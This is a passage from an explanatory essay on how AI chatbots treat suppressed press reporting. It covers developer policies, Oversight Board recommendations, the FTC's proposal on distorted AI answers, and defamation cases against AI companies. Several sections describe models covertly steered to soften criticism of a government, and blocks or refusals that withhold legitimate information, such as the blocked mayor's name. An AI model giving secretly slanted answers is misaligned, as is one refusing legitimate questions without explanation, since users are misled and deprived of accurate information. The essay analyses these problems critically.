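To give the fourth answer, a model has to connect the small number of reports with the law that restricts them. There is little direct evidence on how well models do this. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) cites an experiment by Gyevnar, Kasirzadeh and Shah that used a tampered dataset. AI systems reached false conclusions in about half of 450 trials and detected the manipulation in only 6%.

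Those systems missed a problem in data they had been given. Suppressed reporting may be harder to notice because there is nothing to inspect. But a model has probably learned from other text that a country jails journalists, and the tampered dataset may not have contained a similar clue.

Researchers could test this by giving a model the same set of articles about a ministry twice and changing only one sentence, saying either that the country has a free press or that it jails reporters. If told that the country jails reporters, a model that handled silence well would be less confident that the ministry was honest, but wouldn't conclude that it was corrupt.

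### What developers' rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. When announcing an earlier version, OpenAI said its models should avoid steering users with an agenda and should default to objectivity, while being willing to explore any topic from any perspective. Repeating the ministry's publicity would fit that aim poorly, and so would presuming its guilt.

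OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also commits the company to further transparency when it significantly changes a model's behaviour "due to local laws", especially where the change could affect fundamental human rights. This applies to OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. The company could still make such changes as long as it disclosed them.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both subjects matter when the record is suppressed. A user who asks why the Ministry of Roads is so corrupt, or why it is so well run, has assumed something that one audit doesn't prove.

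Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, and tests this with prompts covering hundreds of political stances. It found Claude Sonnet 4.5 more even-handed than GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about as even-handed as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the test covered American politics, and the same model treated the leaders of different countries unevenly in the Oversight Board's test.

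Published rules also show only how a developer intends its model to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude may not always fit this description. Anthropic promises to be open about such failures, for example in its system cards, the reports it publishes on its models.

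The Oversight Board notes that Google's AI principles and Anthropic's original constitution both refer to human rights, but says it is unclear how AI companies resolve conflicts between those rights and national laws. A user in Bangkok can't tell from a reference to human rights how a chatbot will handle a question about the king.

### What the Oversight Board recommends

The Board mostly recommends that AI companies adopt practices that some social media and search companies already follow. It wants them to disclose how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, starting during training and continuing in regular reports after release. It also wants them to have a public policy for demands that conflict with international human rights law.

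The Board wants the company to tell the user when a legal restriction, a company policy or government pressure leads to a refusal or changes an answer, and to say which restriction it was and which country it came from. Since 2024, Meta has similarly told users when it removes their posts because of a government request.

This is feasible when a developer has written a rule or installed a filter, because the developer knows what it did. It is much harder when a model has learned a habit from its training text, because the developer may not know the habit exists, and the Board itself warns that a model's explanation of a refusal is unreliable. If companies trained models to cite a law whenever they refused, users could get more notices, but the notices could be less accurate.

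The Board recommends checking for learned restrictions at every stage, including the choice of training data, later tuning, safety tests and the filters around the finished model. One useful check would be to run the same requests about many countries before release and publish the refusal rates. A developer could then fix an unexplained gap without knowing exactly what caused it. Suzor, a Board member, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checks, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain many of the effects the Board found.

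The Board also wants developers to explain their approach to the businesses and governments that build products on their models. A bank's customer service tool and a creative writing app may use the same model, and their makers may struggle to override a restriction that the model learned in training.

Which country's law a model follows also matters. The Board gives the example of people in Brisbane who want a flyer for a protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia. The flyer would be legal in Australia, so Saudi law gives a model no reason to refuse to write it.

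A user in Riyadh is a harder case, because the developer may have to obey Saudi law to operate there. Social media companies have sometimes responded to government demands by blocking a post only in the country that objected. An AI company could restrict an answer in the same way and tell the user that it had done so. That would still deprive the user of the information, but it would be better than changing the model for everyone.

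### The US proposal on distorted answers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, proposed to treat some ideological distortion of AI answers as deception in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Its commissioners voted 2–0 to seek public comment, and the agency accepted comments until 31 July (FTC, 2026). In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the agency to issue a policy statement, partly to challenge state laws that he believed would make models alter truthful answers.

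Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the FTC's argument that AI companies have led customers to expect faithful and accurate answers. A company that secretly steers its model towards some other goal could therefore be deceiving them. It could avoid this by disclosing the goal, but a sentence buried in the terms of service might not be enough. Mistakes caused by the limits of the technology would not in themselves count as deception, but misrepresenting how often they happen could.

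Under this theory, a developer might be breaking American law if it secretly trained its model to soften criticism of the Ministry of Roads in return for access to that country's market. It probably wouldn't be if the model did this only because its training text was slanted, since the FTC is concerned with deliberate steering.

FDD thinks this leaves out an important problem. It asked the FTC to require companies to tell users when an answer relies on sources controlled by adversarial states. A chatbot could do this fairly easily for pages it found by searching, but a model usually can't trace what it learned in training to particular documents. The word "adversarial" would also exclude many governments that restrict their press. If the Ministry of Roads belonged to an American ally, users might not be told when an answer relied on its publicity.

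The strongest objections to the proposal concern free speech. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three American advocacy groups, argue that it would violate the First Amendment by letting a government agency judge which answers are accurate enough. They compare it to making a newspaper change its editorial practices or carry a permanent disclaimer because officials thought the paper had an undisclosed ideological aim.

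They also argue that there is no neutral version of a model for the FTC to restore, since developers have to make choices to turn a pretrained model into a useful one. They accept that individual statements can be accurate or inaccurate, but don't think accuracy makes sense as a description of a language model's behaviour as a whole. In the ministry example, anyone with access to the audit could check whether $4 million was missing, but how much of the answer to devote to the audit and how much to the bridges is an editorial judgment.

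The groups doubt that the FTC would apply the policy neutrally. The policy's examples of distortion include correcting supposed "historical injustices" and pursuing "equity", and the groups think these single out one side of a political debate. They warn that a future commission could apply the same power to answers about vaccines or climate science. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026) makes a similar objection, and in it a lawyer for the foundation warns against a "Federal Truth Commission".

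Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. That would be a good defence if a company had advertised its model as unbiased while secretly promoting a government, but a less convincing one if the company had made no such claim and the FTC inferred one from what customers expect.

Calvert (2026) writes in *Chilling Political Dissent* that all but one of the examples in the FTC's proposal were hypothetical, while the Oversight Board measured what models did. But the Board couldn't show that any company intended the result, so its evidence doesn't establish the deliberate steering that worries the FTC.

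### When the subject of an answer can sue

Defamation law may make developers more cautious about powerful people, even where the training data contains plenty of criticism. In England and the United States, a government body such as the Ministry of Roads generally can't sue for defamation. But the minister could sue as an individual, and so could a contractor accused of paying bribes.

An AI company has even less reason than a newspaper to defend a particular statement. Suppose people ask its chatbot about a litigious contractor 100,000 times a year, and each answer earns the company one cent, or $1,000 in total. If answering carries a 1% chance each year of a lawsuit that costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000, so the company would save money by blocking the contractor's name.

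In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely said that he went to prison for bribery. He had in fact helped expose the bribery. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write his name. The block was probably a response to his complaint. It prevented ChatGPT from repeating the false accusation, but also from telling people what he had exposed.

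Damages have not been easy to win in the early American cases. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued because ChatGPT's answer to a journalist included a made-up claim that he had been accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the claim. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he was entitled to damages.

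*Wolf River Electric v. Google* involves a more direct claim of financial harm. Wolf River, a Minnesota solar company, sued in 2025, alleging that an AI summary in Google's search results falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company, and that it lost customers as a result. Someone choosing a solar installer is much less likely to investigate such a claim than a journalist writing about a court case.

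A settlement can also give a plaintiff influence over a developer. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled that August, and Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI. His complaint was reasonable, but a government minister with a reasonable complaint about a bribe that a chatbot invented might also use a settlement to ask for more favorable treatment in general.

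There is still a strong case for holding developers liable. Models do generate false accusations, and the people accused may have no other way to get them corrected. People can find a false claim about them in a newspaper, but a chatbot may repeat one in thousands of private conversations they never see. The developer is also in the best position to prevent these errors. Without any liability, the harm falls mainly on people like Hood.

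Developers' incentives depend on which errors the law punishes. If a developer were liable for ignoring a complaint about an invented accusation, but not for accurately describing a newspaper's report, it would have a good reason to improve its model and less reason to block names. But under English law, someone who repeats an allegation can be liable as if they had made it themselves, so even a careful answer about the missing $4 million could carry some risk if it named the minister.
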